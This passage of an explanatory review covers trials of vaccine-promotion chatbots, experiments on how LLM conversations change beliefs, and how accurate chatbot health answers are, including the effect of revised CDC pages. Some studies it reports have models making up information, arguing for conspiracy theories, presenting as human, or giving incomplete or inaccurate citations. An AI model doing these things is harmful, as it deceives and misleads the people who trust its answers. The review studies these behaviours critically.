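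Live conversation probably played a minor part, because 117 of the 187 people with the hybrid chatbot never asked it a question, and on average people completed only 1.6 of the four sessions. The other differences from the control group were the tailored videos, the list of nearby hospitals and the box to tick for when and where to go. Questions about their plans at every session may also have prompted some people to act. The trial did not test any of these separately.

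A year later, the hybrid group had 20 more vaccinated people than the control group. It had 11 fewer who did not intend to have the vaccine in the next year, and 16 fewer who intended to have it but had made no plans for the coming month. The difference seems to come more from people acting on an intention to be vaccinated than from unwilling people changing their minds, although some may well have done both.

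The program in the flu trial barely conversed. It asked about people's plans and sent the matching video, and Wang and colleagues concede that it might not meet current definitions of a chatbot. Both groups used it, so the trial compared tailored content with standard content. The standard video covered who could get the vaccine, when and where. The tailored videos were a minute longer and, depending on the viewer, explained the risks of flu, responded to worries about side effects or listed the addresses of places offering free vaccination.

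The gain of 15 per 100 may be somewhat too high. By chance, 77 people in the tailored group had received a flu vaccine in each of the previous three years, compared with 58 controls. People with that habit tend to get vaccinated again whatever video they watch. The trial's whole effect amounts to 30 vaccinations, so these 19 extra people could account for a fair part of it, and the analysis did not adjust for the difference. The pneumococcal trial did not have this problem, since slightly fewer people in its hybrid group than in its control group had received a flu vaccine that season.

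The same Hong Kong researchers have since tried an LLM. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, 45 older adults could ask GPT-4o about flu vaccination for a month. After three months, 15 of them had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 in a comparison group. All 23 had receipts for their vaccinations.

The study was not randomized. The comparison group came from a separate survey about health behaviour, while the chatbot group had agreed to try a flu vaccine app and got an extra phone interview after the first month. Either difference could raise uptake. The adjusted odds of vaccination were 2.72 times as high in the chatbot group, but the confidence interval starts at 1.01, so a different decision by one or two people could have made the result non-significant. None of the 8 people who never opened the chatbot got the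 vaccine, unlike the apparent non-users in China, but 8 people are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers call for a full randomized trial.

#### South Asian adults

A rise from 2% to 68% would be extraordinary for any vaccination programme, let alone a chatbot with prewritten replies. Some features of the design favour a large effect. The app worked in English, Urdu and Nepali and could read its messages aloud, which matters for people who struggle with official leaflets. It explained how to book, and users could contact research assistants from their own community. The control group received no vaccine information from the researchers, so the measured effect also includes whatever eight reminders would have achieved without the chatbot.

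The main weakness is that Wong and colleagues randomized six community centres, three to each group, instead of individuals. With so few centres, randomization can't be relied on to even out the differences between them, even with 600 people recruited. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six centres for the chatbot group. So if three centres were going to have high uptake anyway, perhaps because their staff were keen on vaccination, all three would land in the chatbot group one time in 20.

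The results were also far from the uptake the team had planned for, which was 15% among controls and 30% with the chatbot. Actual uptake was a small fraction of the expected rate among controls and more than double the expected rate in the chatbot group. The estimated relative effect, corrected for the small number of centres, ranges from 9 to 137 times. The benefit is probably real, because vaccinations were checked against records and only two people left the trial. But no health agency should expect 66 extra vaccinations per 100 people until a trial with many more centres has found something similar.

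### Why willing people stay unvaccinated

The South Asian trial also tested the same app with the same people for COVID-19 vaccines, but the result was quite different. Right after the four weeks, the average intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine had risen from 6.8 to 7.3 in the chatbot group and fallen from 6.8 to 6.0 among controls. Yet three months later, only 7 of the 306 people in the chatbot group and 2 of the 304 controls had received one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

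Wong and colleagues think timing was the reason. Hong Kong had lifted its restrictions, people were less worried about infection, and officials recommended another booster only for priority groups. It was easy to tell a researcher that you would probably have the vaccine, but there was little reason to set aside an afternoon for it, so the chatbot would have looked successful if the trial had measured only intentions.

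In China, the obstacles to vaccination were cost and supply. The chatbot led nearly three times as many parents to consult a health professional as in the control group, but only about one in seven of them vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with about one in ten in the control group.

About 44% of the families in the trial earned less than 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) a year. At that income, one dose of the imported vaccine, at $183, costs nearly five days' earnings, and one dose of the Chinese-made version, at $48, costs a little over one day's. Families who could afford the imported vaccine then faced the waiting list. Hou and colleagues suggest that cost and waiting times may have kept consultations from leading to vaccinations, and they caution that their results may not apply where schools give the vaccine free.

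Making vaccines free helps, but many people who want a free vaccine still don't get it. By the end of the pneumococcal trial in Hong Kong, where the vaccine was free, 102 people in the hybrid chatbot group had received the vaccine or intended to, and 55 of them (54%) had received it. In the standard group it was 35 of 92 (38%). In the Chinese chatbot group it was 92 of 917 willing parents (10%), including those who had only made an appointment. Price is only part of the difference, because the Hong Kong participants had over a year to act and the Chinese parents had two weeks.

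Small practical obstacles can be enough to stop people from getting vaccinated. Before building their chatbot, Brown and colleagues asked residents of Chaco what made it hard to get the vaccine. People did not know when and where they could have it, the government had not told them directly that they were eligible, and the opening hours online were out of date. A chatbot can easily fix these problems if somebody keeps its list of clinics current. Booking an appointment for everyone by default would probably achieve more. Brown and colleagues cite trials in which default appointments raised uptake by close to 10 percentage points, compared with a few points for most nudges. They could not try this in Chaco because it had no booking system.

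Chatbots that answer questions without removing obstacles to vaccination have done less well. The report on the pneumococcal trial, *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, mentions an earlier chatbot that answered Pakistani caregivers' questions about childhood vaccines. Users' children were not significantly more likely than non-users' children to have had the pneumococcal vaccine.

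Official messages can fail in the same way. *Moving beyond the average* reanalyses a vaccination trial that included cash payments. Six weeks after the vaccine became available, 23.9% of people who had got a CDC health message had verified vaccinations, compared with 28.4% of the placebo group. The rate was 43.1% in the group with a small payment but only 27.3% in the group with a larger one. That difference is hard to explain, and it is a reason not to assume that money solves the problem.

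The evidence makes it fairly clear that a vaccine chatbot is most likely to raise uptake among people who are already willing, in places where the vaccine is available and affordable and the remaining difficulty is finding out how to get it. The case is weaker where people doubt the vaccine itself. LSHTM reports that the Chinese trial's team is working to bring its chatbot to other countries, including Japan, where hesitancy about the HPV vaccine has long been a concern. Since the chatbot did not measurably raise confidence or willingness in China, its success there is a weak guide to how it would do in Japan.

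### Trials under way

Some new trials still focus on outcomes other than vaccination. The trial listing site Syfrah (2026) describes one on childhood vaccines in which the main outcome is how well parents can tell true statements from false ones. The Center for Global Development published an account of another chatbot experiment, whose researchers relied on willingness and intentions instead of verified uptake and call this "a key limitation".

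Xiaoli Nan's project in Maryland should provide better evidence. The University of Maryland lists attitudes, intentions and verified vaccine uptake as the key outcomes of the project's two HPV trials. Measuring all three in the same parents would show whether those whose intentions rise are the ones who vaccinate, or whether, as in China, people can act without any visible change of mind.

According to the University of Maryland, language models draft a large set of possible replies for the chatbot in advance, experts edit and approve them, and the software picks the one that best suits what a parent has written. The trials will therefore not test a model that writes its own replies during the conversation.

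The American setting differs from the Chinese one in ways that could raise or lower the effect. About 61% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have had the HPV vaccine, so parents whose children are still unvaccinated may be harder to persuade than parents in Anhui, where hardly anyone had vaccinated yet. But a parent who agrees during the clinic trial in Baltimore may be able to have the child vaccinated at the same visit, without having to make an appointment or remember to come back. If uptake rises in the clinics but not in the online trial, the most likely reason would be easy access.

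An LLM trial with parents of girls in junior high school, also listed by Syfrah (2026), will follow families for two months instead of two weeks and check parents' reports against a vaccination database. It is due to finish in December 2027. Like the Chinese trial, it counts girls with an appointment the same as girls who have had the vaccine, so its main result will be hard to interpret unless the researchers report the two groups separately.

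## Which parts of a conversation change minds?

Most trials of vaccine chatbots compare a complete chatbot with something else, so they can't show which part of the conversation caused any change. The three main explanations are that the chatbot offers facts that answer the person's own reasons, that it tailors the conversation to who the person is, and that it is warm, brief and respectful of the person's right to choose. The experiments that best separate these explanations are about conspiracy theories and politics, and their results mostly support the explanation based on facts. Knowing more about the person adds little, and there is hardly any evidence that a warm manner persuades by itself.

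A mother might fear that the HPV vaccine could make her daughter infertile. A chatbot could respond with facts, telling her what studies of the vaccine and fertility found. It could tailor those facts, presenting them differently to a religious mother than to a secular one. It could also rely on its manner, acknowledging her worry, keeping its reply short and reminding her that the decision is hers. A good chatbot may do all of this at once, so to learn which part changes minds, researchers have to vary one part and keep the rest the same.

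### The conspiracy experiment

Most of the support for the facts explanation comes from one paper, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which reported on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

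The model then received the person's explanation and rating, with instructions to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The same quoted phrase appears in the Pennsylvania team's HPV prompt. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

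Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. Compared with controls, it fell by 16.8 points more in the first of two studies (d = 1.15) and 12.3 points more in the second (d = 0.79). In the first study, most people still believed their theory after discussing it, but 27% ended up rating their belief below 50, compared with 2% of controls. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The conversation did not reduce belief in true theories, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, although only about 1% of people had named one.

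The team questioned people from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and their average belief had barely changed. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

These figures are as first published, and their exact values should be treated with some caution. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, by Phelan, summarizes a notice that the journal Science issued about the paper in 2026. The team had applied its screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected dataset of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The fall of about 20% and its persistence for two months both remain after the correction. In Retraction Watch's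 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The main result looks solid, but it doesn't prove that facts were responsible. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that every conversation mixed arguments with social cues, and that they could not confirm how people changed their minds. Some believers might have softened simply because the chatbot engaged seriously with their theory for eight minutes.

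### Taking the conversation apart

In *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025), the same three researchers then assigned 1,297 people (by coincidence, the same number as in the Pennsylvania trial) to eight versions of a debunking conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when the model kept its replies concise, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when they had instructions to debate it. It did not fall when the model tried to persuade people without presenting any evidence against their theory.

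This experiment is the best evidence for the facts explanation, because it randomly assigned people to get evidence or not. But a chatbot that argues for several minutes without ever giving a reason is strange, and it may have annoyed people as well as leaving them uninformed. The experiment also doesn't show whether any relevant facts would work or whether they have to address the person's own reasons.

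*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Some of them thought the attack was faked, and others thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an LLM reduced these beliefs more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet about the shooting did (d = 0.38). However, the fact sheet may not have addressed what made a particular believer suspicious. A text that answered the most common theories would have been a harder test for the chatbot. In the two HPV trials, the official pages covered most parents' worries and did about as well as the conversation.

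*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. The experiments compared two kinds of conversation with an LLM, one focused on information and one tailored to the person's values. Both fact-checked the person's own claim, and both worked better than simply stating that the claim was incorrect. The two did not differ significantly, so appealing to people's values brought no detectable gain over giving them evidence.

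Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the approach also works on older and more hostile beliefs.

### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

People may be less defensive with a machine because it doesn't obviously take a side and they can't embarrass themselves in front of it. If so, the same facts would persuade less when they seemed to come from a person. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people who believed either a conspiracy theory or something else that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", but everyone talked to GPT-4o. In half the conversations, the model also imitated a human style.

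Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. In the expert group, 45% of people made comments that showed they thought they had talked to a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points, but the other beliefs fell by only 5. Vaccine chatbots may therefore have a smaller effect on parents who overestimate a side effect, since they usually don't suspect a conspiracy.

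*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a different result. American and British adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew it was an AI and by 13 among people who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. It rose by 1 point among controls, who discussed the fire department. The team had expected people to be more open with an AI.

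Part of this gap may come from whom the team chose to analyse. It excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the original human-label group, and replaced them with new recruits. The AI group had no equivalent exclusion. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the excluded people had not changed their minds at all, the average fall with the human label would have been about 9 points, and the gap would have shrunk from 6 points to 2. If they had changed as much as the AI group, the gap would have been about 4 points.

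Even so, the source probably matters to some people. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people with more trust in AI and in institutions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people rated a model less persuasive after researchers led them to see it as biased. In the conspiracy transcripts, Wardle and colleagues found people who dismissed the chatbot as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Facts are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the chatbot believes whatever the authorities tell it. Health agencies sometimes try to draw on a profession's credibility, but the Chinese school trial can't show whether its chatbot's nurse persona helped, because it didn't test a version without the persona.

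### More claims, more persuasion

The largest study of how AI persuades is about British politics, not health. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to change their view.

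For each conversation, the software chose one of eight sets of instructions at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as possible, moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with no persuasive conversation. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Two well-known techniques did worse than the simplest instruction: moral reframing, which connects an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences without judgment. Deep canvassing has much in common with motivational interviewing, which did not reduce vaccine hesitancy in the Hong Kong course.

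The team then counted the checkable claims. Models were generally more persuasive under instructions that produced more of these claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to provide evidence may also write longer replies or sound more certain, and those differences could explain part of the link between claims and persuasion.

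Giving the model details about the person, or training it on such details, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. In the simplest version, the model got the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it, much as in the conspiracy experiment. People whose details the model didn't get could still type their reasons into the chat and get a reply, so the result doesn't show that answering people's own reasons is useless. It suggests that a vaccine chatbot gains little from knowing a parent's age, politics or opinions in advance, as long as it responds to what the parent writes.

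#### Persuasion and accuracy

Instructions to use facts persuaded people most, but they also produced some of the least accurate conversations. With these instructions, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, while the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Accuracy also fell for GPT-4.5. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims counted as accurate.

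The errors do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce a great many claims runs out of accurate ones. False claims can still persuade, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could argue for conspiracy theories about as effectively as against them. Evidence may therefore persuade people because it seems relevant and convincing, whether or not it is correct.

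#### Is it the back-and-forth?

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a model to a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. This is good evidence that conversations can persuade people more than short texts do. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and probably contained much more information, so the back-and-forth may not be what made them more persuasive.

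The cancer-screening trial, reported in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, was a fairer comparison in one respect, because people had to spend at least three minutes with either format. GPT-4.1 wrote both the single message and the chatbot's replies, and tailored both to details such as the person's age and gender. The chatbot had no significant advantage, so the researchers also tested whether the two formats were equivalent, defined as a difference of no more than 4.3 points in the intention to do a stool test. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3.1 points in favour of the message to 4.8 in favour of the chatbot, just too wide to establish equivalence. The result for colonoscopy was also inconclusive, so conversation may still have added a little.

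People in this trial rated 13 possible reasons for avoiding screening, and none of these ratings changed detectably in any group. This fits poorly with the facts explanation, because if the AI had raised intentions by answering people's reasons, at least some of those reasons should have become less important to them. Perhaps the messages made screening seem more urgent, or reminded people of something they already thought they should do.

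### Warmth and respect for choice

The cancer trial's chatbot was supposed to use motivational interviewing, but it mostly taught. About 65% of its turns contained teaching, while 22% checked on the person's emotions and about 1% invited them to take another perspective. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether a skilled counselling style would work.

A Belgian experiment on COVID-19 vaccination tested a chatbot's manner more directly. In the spring of 2021, Trzebiński and colleagues assigned 196 unvaccinated adults to one of two versions of a chatbot that matched questions to prepared answers. One version gave plain answers, and the other added phrases that expressed understanding for the user and support for their freedom to decide. With prepared answers, researchers can change the tone and keep the information the same, which is difficult with an LLM. The team also varied whether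 an expert or a layperson endorsed the chatbot, but this had no effect.

The kind phrases didn't make people feel freer to decide for themselves, even when the chatbot answered most of their questions. When it often replied "I do not understand", people felt less free with the kind phrases than with the plain version, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Feeling less free seemed to make them less willing to use the chatbot again or recommend it. The effect on their intention to get vaccinated was in the same direction but marginal. Trzebiński and colleagues had predicted something like this, because people expect more from a chatbot with a humanlike manner and are then disappointed when it works badly.

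Only 5 of the 196 people had refused an invitation to get vaccinated, and most had not received one yet, so the experiment provides little evidence about how firm sceptics react to a sympathetic tone. LLMs also rarely say that they don't understand a question. When they fail, they are more likely to give a fluent answer to the wrong question, which might irritate people less or take them longer to notice.

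Short replies have had mixed results. They still reduced conspiracy beliefs in *Just the facts*, but the short-reply chatbot in Pennsylvania did worse than the government pages. A short answer can contain the one fact a person needs, but a limit of three short sentences may sometimes leave it out.

### Why transcripts can mislead

The Belgian team randomized who got the kind phrases, but not how often the chatbot failed to understand people. People with unusual worries probably saw "I do not understand" more often, and they may also have disliked the kind phrases more. If so, the phrases could have backfired because of who these people were, not because the chatbot had failed them.

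This problem is more serious with LLMs because users help shape the style of the replies. A chatbot gives warm, detailed answers to a curious parent who asks friendly questions, and shorter, stiffer ones to a parent who types "not interested". Researchers who later search the transcripts will find larger gains in the warm conversations, even if the warmth had no effect.

Suppose 100 parents use the same chatbot. Fifty are open to persuasion and gain 20 points whatever its tone, and the other fifty gain nothing. The chatbot is warm with 40 of the open parents and 10 of the closed ones, and cool with the rest. Parents who got warm replies gain an average of 16 points (40 × 20 ÷ 50), and those who got cool replies gain 4 (10 × 20 ÷ 50). Tone has no effect in this example, but warmth appears to add 12 points because most of the open parents got warm replies.

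Randomly assigning parents to a chatbot or a leaflet doesn't solve this, because the chatbot users who get warm replies still aren't chosen at random. Statistical adjustment helps only if the researchers have measured whatever made some parents more open. The Pennsylvania comparison of two chatbot styles is stronger evidence than an analysis of that trial's transcripts, because the team assigned the styles at random.

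People's own explanations have similar weaknesses. In *Just the facts*, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational use of evidence, but people don't always know why they changed their minds. Ballot and colleagues found that people who saw their partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, and someone who has just accepted an argument is likely to think it was fair.

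A better experiment would have a model write a warm and a plain version of each reply, with the same facts in both, and show the parent one at random. It could then randomly choose between facts that address the parent's own worry and equally accurate facts that don't.

### Why a belief might outlast an intention

The fall in conspiracy belief lasted at least two months. In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Parents in the Pennsylvania trial lost more than half of their gain in intention to vaccinate against HPV within 15 days. Nobody has compared these outcomes in a single experiment, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

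One possibility is that beliefs and intentions depend on different things. Someone who learns why the steel argument about 9/11 is wrong loses a reason for their belief, and the argument will still be wrong two months later. An intention to vaccinate a child depends on beliefs about the vaccine, but also on how urgent vaccination seems. A conversation can make it seem more urgent for an afternoon without having any effect on urgency two weeks later. The Hong Kong course gives this idea only weak support, because the chatbot group's lead in confidence outlasted its lead in readiness but was never statistically significant.

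The political results fit this explanation less well. Agreeing with a housing policy doesn't require booking an appointment, yet most of the effect on political opinions disappeared within a month. Perhaps people kept hearing arguments from the other side. Ballot and colleagues point out that the most common topic in the conspiracy experiment was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Few people come across new arguments about that in an ordinary month. Parents keep hearing about vaccines from friends and on social media, so even their beliefs about safety might be less stable than the conspiracy results suggest.

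Researchers running a vaccine trial could help settle this by asking the same parents at every follow-up how safe they think the vaccine is and how likely they are to get it for their child. If parents' intention to vaccinate faded but their belief in the vaccine's safety didn't, a reminder with a booking link would probably help more than another conversation. If both faded, parents might need to hear the evidence again.

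## How accurate are the answers, and whose facts do they follow?

If chatbots persuade mostly through facts, parents need those facts to be right, because wrong ones can persuade too. Recent evidence suggests that the best-known chatbot is accurate on familiar myths, such as the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. There is less reason to trust chatbots on who needs which dose and when, because public tests have barely covered those questions. A common safeguard is to tie a chatbot to official documents, but this depends on the documents staying accurate. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, and scientists say the new version is wrong.

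### Myths are easier than schedules

"Vaccines do not cause autism" is a general claim that applies to every child in every country. So many articles and health pages repeat it that a model's training text contains the right answer many times. The myth is just as common in that text, but often appears with a rebuttal.

An answer such as "Your daughter needs one more dose" applies a clinical rule to one person. Whether it is right depends on the vaccine, her age, her previous doses, her health, the country and the date of the latest guidance. Suppose a girl had her first HPV dose at 14 and is now 16. Under the schedule that American doctors followed for years, children who start before their 15th birthday need two doses, so she needs one more. If an illness has weakened her immune system, she needs two more, for a total of three. In England, which switched to a single dose for most teenagers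 in 2023, she needs none.

Because the girl is 16 now, a chatbot could easily make the mistake of applying the rule for people who start at 15 or older. It would then tell her mother that two more doses are due, in a reply that sounded as confident as a correct one.

Contraindications, the medical reasons for not giving someone a vaccine, are harder still, because the parent may not mention the crucial fact. The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine contains live, weakened viruses, so doctors do not give it to people with severely weakened immune systems. "Yes, it is safe and recommended" is a good answer for nearly every parent who asks, but it could endanger a boy on chemotherapy if his mother doesn't mention his treatment and the chatbot doesn't ask about his health.

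Errors are therefore likely to be concentrated in the clinical rules. Advice from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) reflects a similar worry. Its staff gave ChatGPT a message from a patient who had just had a COVID-19 vaccine, was still not pregnant and wanted to know why her doctor had recommended the vaccine. Within ten seconds, ChatGPT drafted a reply that acknowledged her concern and reassured her. The staff recommend using AI for the framework of such a reply, but tell doctors to check any medical information in it themselves.

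Models also tend to be less accurate about health claims in languages structured very differently from English, including Persian, Hindi and Chinese, so an agency that has tested its chatbot only in English knows little about how accurate the other versions are. The Hong Kong app for South Asian adults largely avoided this problem by using prewritten replies, which a fluent speaker can check once.

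Even a low error rate adds up over many conversations. In the GPT-4 Turbo trial, about 0.4% of the model's factual claims were medically inaccurate. If errors fell at random and each conversation contained 10 claims, about 4% of conversations would include at least one error (1 − 0.996¹⁰). With 25 claims, the share would be nearly 10%. But errors probably don't fall at random. If they cluster in conversations about unusual medical histories, fewer parents will see one, but those who do will be the parents an error could harm most.

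### Tests of public chatbots

Most people who ask an AI about vaccines use a general chatbot, not one that a health agency has built and checked. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five general chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. In February 2025, researchers asked each one 10 questions on each of five subjects, including vaccines and cancer. The chatbots did best on vaccines, but according to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers still rated 22% of those answers as problematic.

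The 22% is 11 answers out of 50, a sample so small that the true rate for questions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The researchers also designed their questions to push the models towards misinformation, so a parent who asks a neutral question should get a bad answer less often. The 22% is not comparable with the 0.4% from the GPT-4 Turbo trial, because the first is a share of whole answers and the second is a share of single claims. The models tested are also nearly two years old now.

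The audit's findings on sources are more worrying. When the chatbots gave references, the typical list was only 40% complete, and none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate one. They refused to answer only 2 of the 250 questions. KFF, which has followed chatbots' answers since 2023, found similar problems with citations. Gemini sometimes got details of studies wrong, and Copilot's links sometimes led to other people's summaries instead of the research. A parent who tried to check an answer could have been left unsure whether it was right. Many may not try, since most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident that they can tell what is true, according to KFF.

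#### ChatGPT and measles

A newer test, reported in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026), gives a better impression. By early October 2026, Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases that year, the most of any state. Staff at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT questions that parents were likely to have: whether the vaccine causes autism, whether its ingredients are toxic, whether it has killed more people than measles has, and whether healthy food protects a child.

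ChatGPT strongly recommended measles vaccination. It said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, explained what each ingredient is for, and noted that no diet protects against measles the way the vaccine does. It also gave the CDC's schedule of a first dose at 12 to 15 months and a second at 4 to 6 years.

The staff then asked for help avoiding the vaccine. They asked what to tell a doctor to support refusing it, and ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to prepare questions for the paediatrician. When they asked for a practice near Philadelphia that would let them skip the vaccine, it found one that accepts unvaccinated children, but pointed out that accepting them is different from signing exemptions.

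ChatGPT gave one poor reply, when the staff asked for key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine. It said it would separate papers on real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed no papers. A parent who already suspects a cover-up would probably take that as evasion. The question has a good answer, because the vaccine does have known side effects. ChatGPT mentioned some of them elsewhere, including fever, rash and, more rarely, seizures caused by fever.

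Ross calls the test informal, and it should count as a spot check. ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on different days, and none of the questions Ross lists is about a child who has a medical condition or has missed a dose. The only clinical rule Ross reports is the standard schedule, which is one of the easiest to get right.

### When the official page changes

Until late 2025, a developer who wanted reliable American vaccine information could connect a chatbot to the CDC's website. Its page on autism said then that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* dates the change to 19 November 2025. The new text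 says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reports that the new wording reflects the long-held views of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Andrew Nixon, his department's communications director, said the update was meant to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation told ABC 17 News that no CDC scientist had vetted the text and that it came from administrators in Kennedy's department.

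The new sentence is misleading in a way that is hard for software to catch. A fact-checker who takes it literally might pass it, because no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only that any effect is too small for the study to have detected. Studies can't rule out that carrots cause autism by that standard either. But a worried parent will take the sentence to mean that scientists suspect a link.

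If the source has changed, a model that retrieves from it can repeat it accurately and still mislead the parent. Developers often test such systems by checking whether each answer agrees with the retrieved passage, a check that would miss this problem.

The answer also depends on which passage the software finds. Disability Scoop reports that other pages on the CDC and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) websites still stated that studies show no link. The revised page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who had made such statements a condition of supporting Kennedy's appointment. Software that cuts pages into short passages could easily separate the heading from its footnote.

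| Passage retrieved for "Do vaccines cause autism?" | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| New text of the CDC page | Studies have not ruled out a link |
| The heading of the same page, without its footnote | Vaccines do not cause autism |
| Another CDC or FDA page not yet revised | Studies show no link |
| A copy of the CDC page saved before 19 November 2025 | Studies show no link, with a citation to text the CDC has withdrawn |

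Two mothers who phrase the same question differently could get opposite answers from the same chatbot, each with a CDC citation.

Pages can also disappear. The CDC took down its explanation of why it recommended COVID-19 vaccination during pregnancy and posted a notice that it was updating the content, according to HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*. If a pregnant woman asks about the vaccine, a chatbot limited to CDC pages must either decline to answer or rely on what the model learned in training, which retrieval was supposed to prevent.

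In October 2026, nearly eleven months after the CDC revised its page, ChatGPT's answer on autism contradicted the new version, even though ChatGPT cited the CDC on doses. It presumably had access to web search, since it found a local practice, so it may have drawn on other sources as well as the CDC page, or relied on its training. One revised page has less influence on a system with many sources. But that could be harmful if an agency changed a dose schedule for good reasons and the model kept repeating the old one.

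Neither the audit nor the Pennsylvania test compared the same chatbots' answers to the same questions before and after the revision, so they can't show how much the revision has changed those answers. Anyone who had saved the earlier replies could easily make that comparison.

### A chatbot with only government sources

The US government has since built a chatbot on this principle. America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources". In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) cites the head of the project as saying that it was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. For now it only answers questions, but the plan is to connect it to federal agencies' services later.

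On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a health summit that AI can offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Gounder reported mixed results from 37 questions put to America.gov on autism, vaccines and other health subjects. The site's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so a parent who has read the CDC page and then asks America.gov for a second opinion may get the CDC's position again in different words.

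This is a problem with the design more than with the model. Gemini and Grok were trained on far more than government websites, so either could probably give the standard scientific answer on autism if its sources weren't restricted. The restriction prevents some invented facts, but it also excludes statements from the paediatric societies that dispute the CDC's new text.

A chatbot's answers depend on its source documents and on rules that its operator can change. In its first hours, the US government's chatbot, America.gov, contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions, though it continued to correct other claims of his, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. This case concerned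 elections, not vaccines, but it shows how fast an official chatbot's answers can change while its documents stay the same.

### Designing for sources that change

A saved copy of the CDC's old autism page would have protected a chatbot's answers from the revision, but a saved dose schedule could be out of date within months. So it makes sense to treat questions about autism differently from questions about dose schedules.

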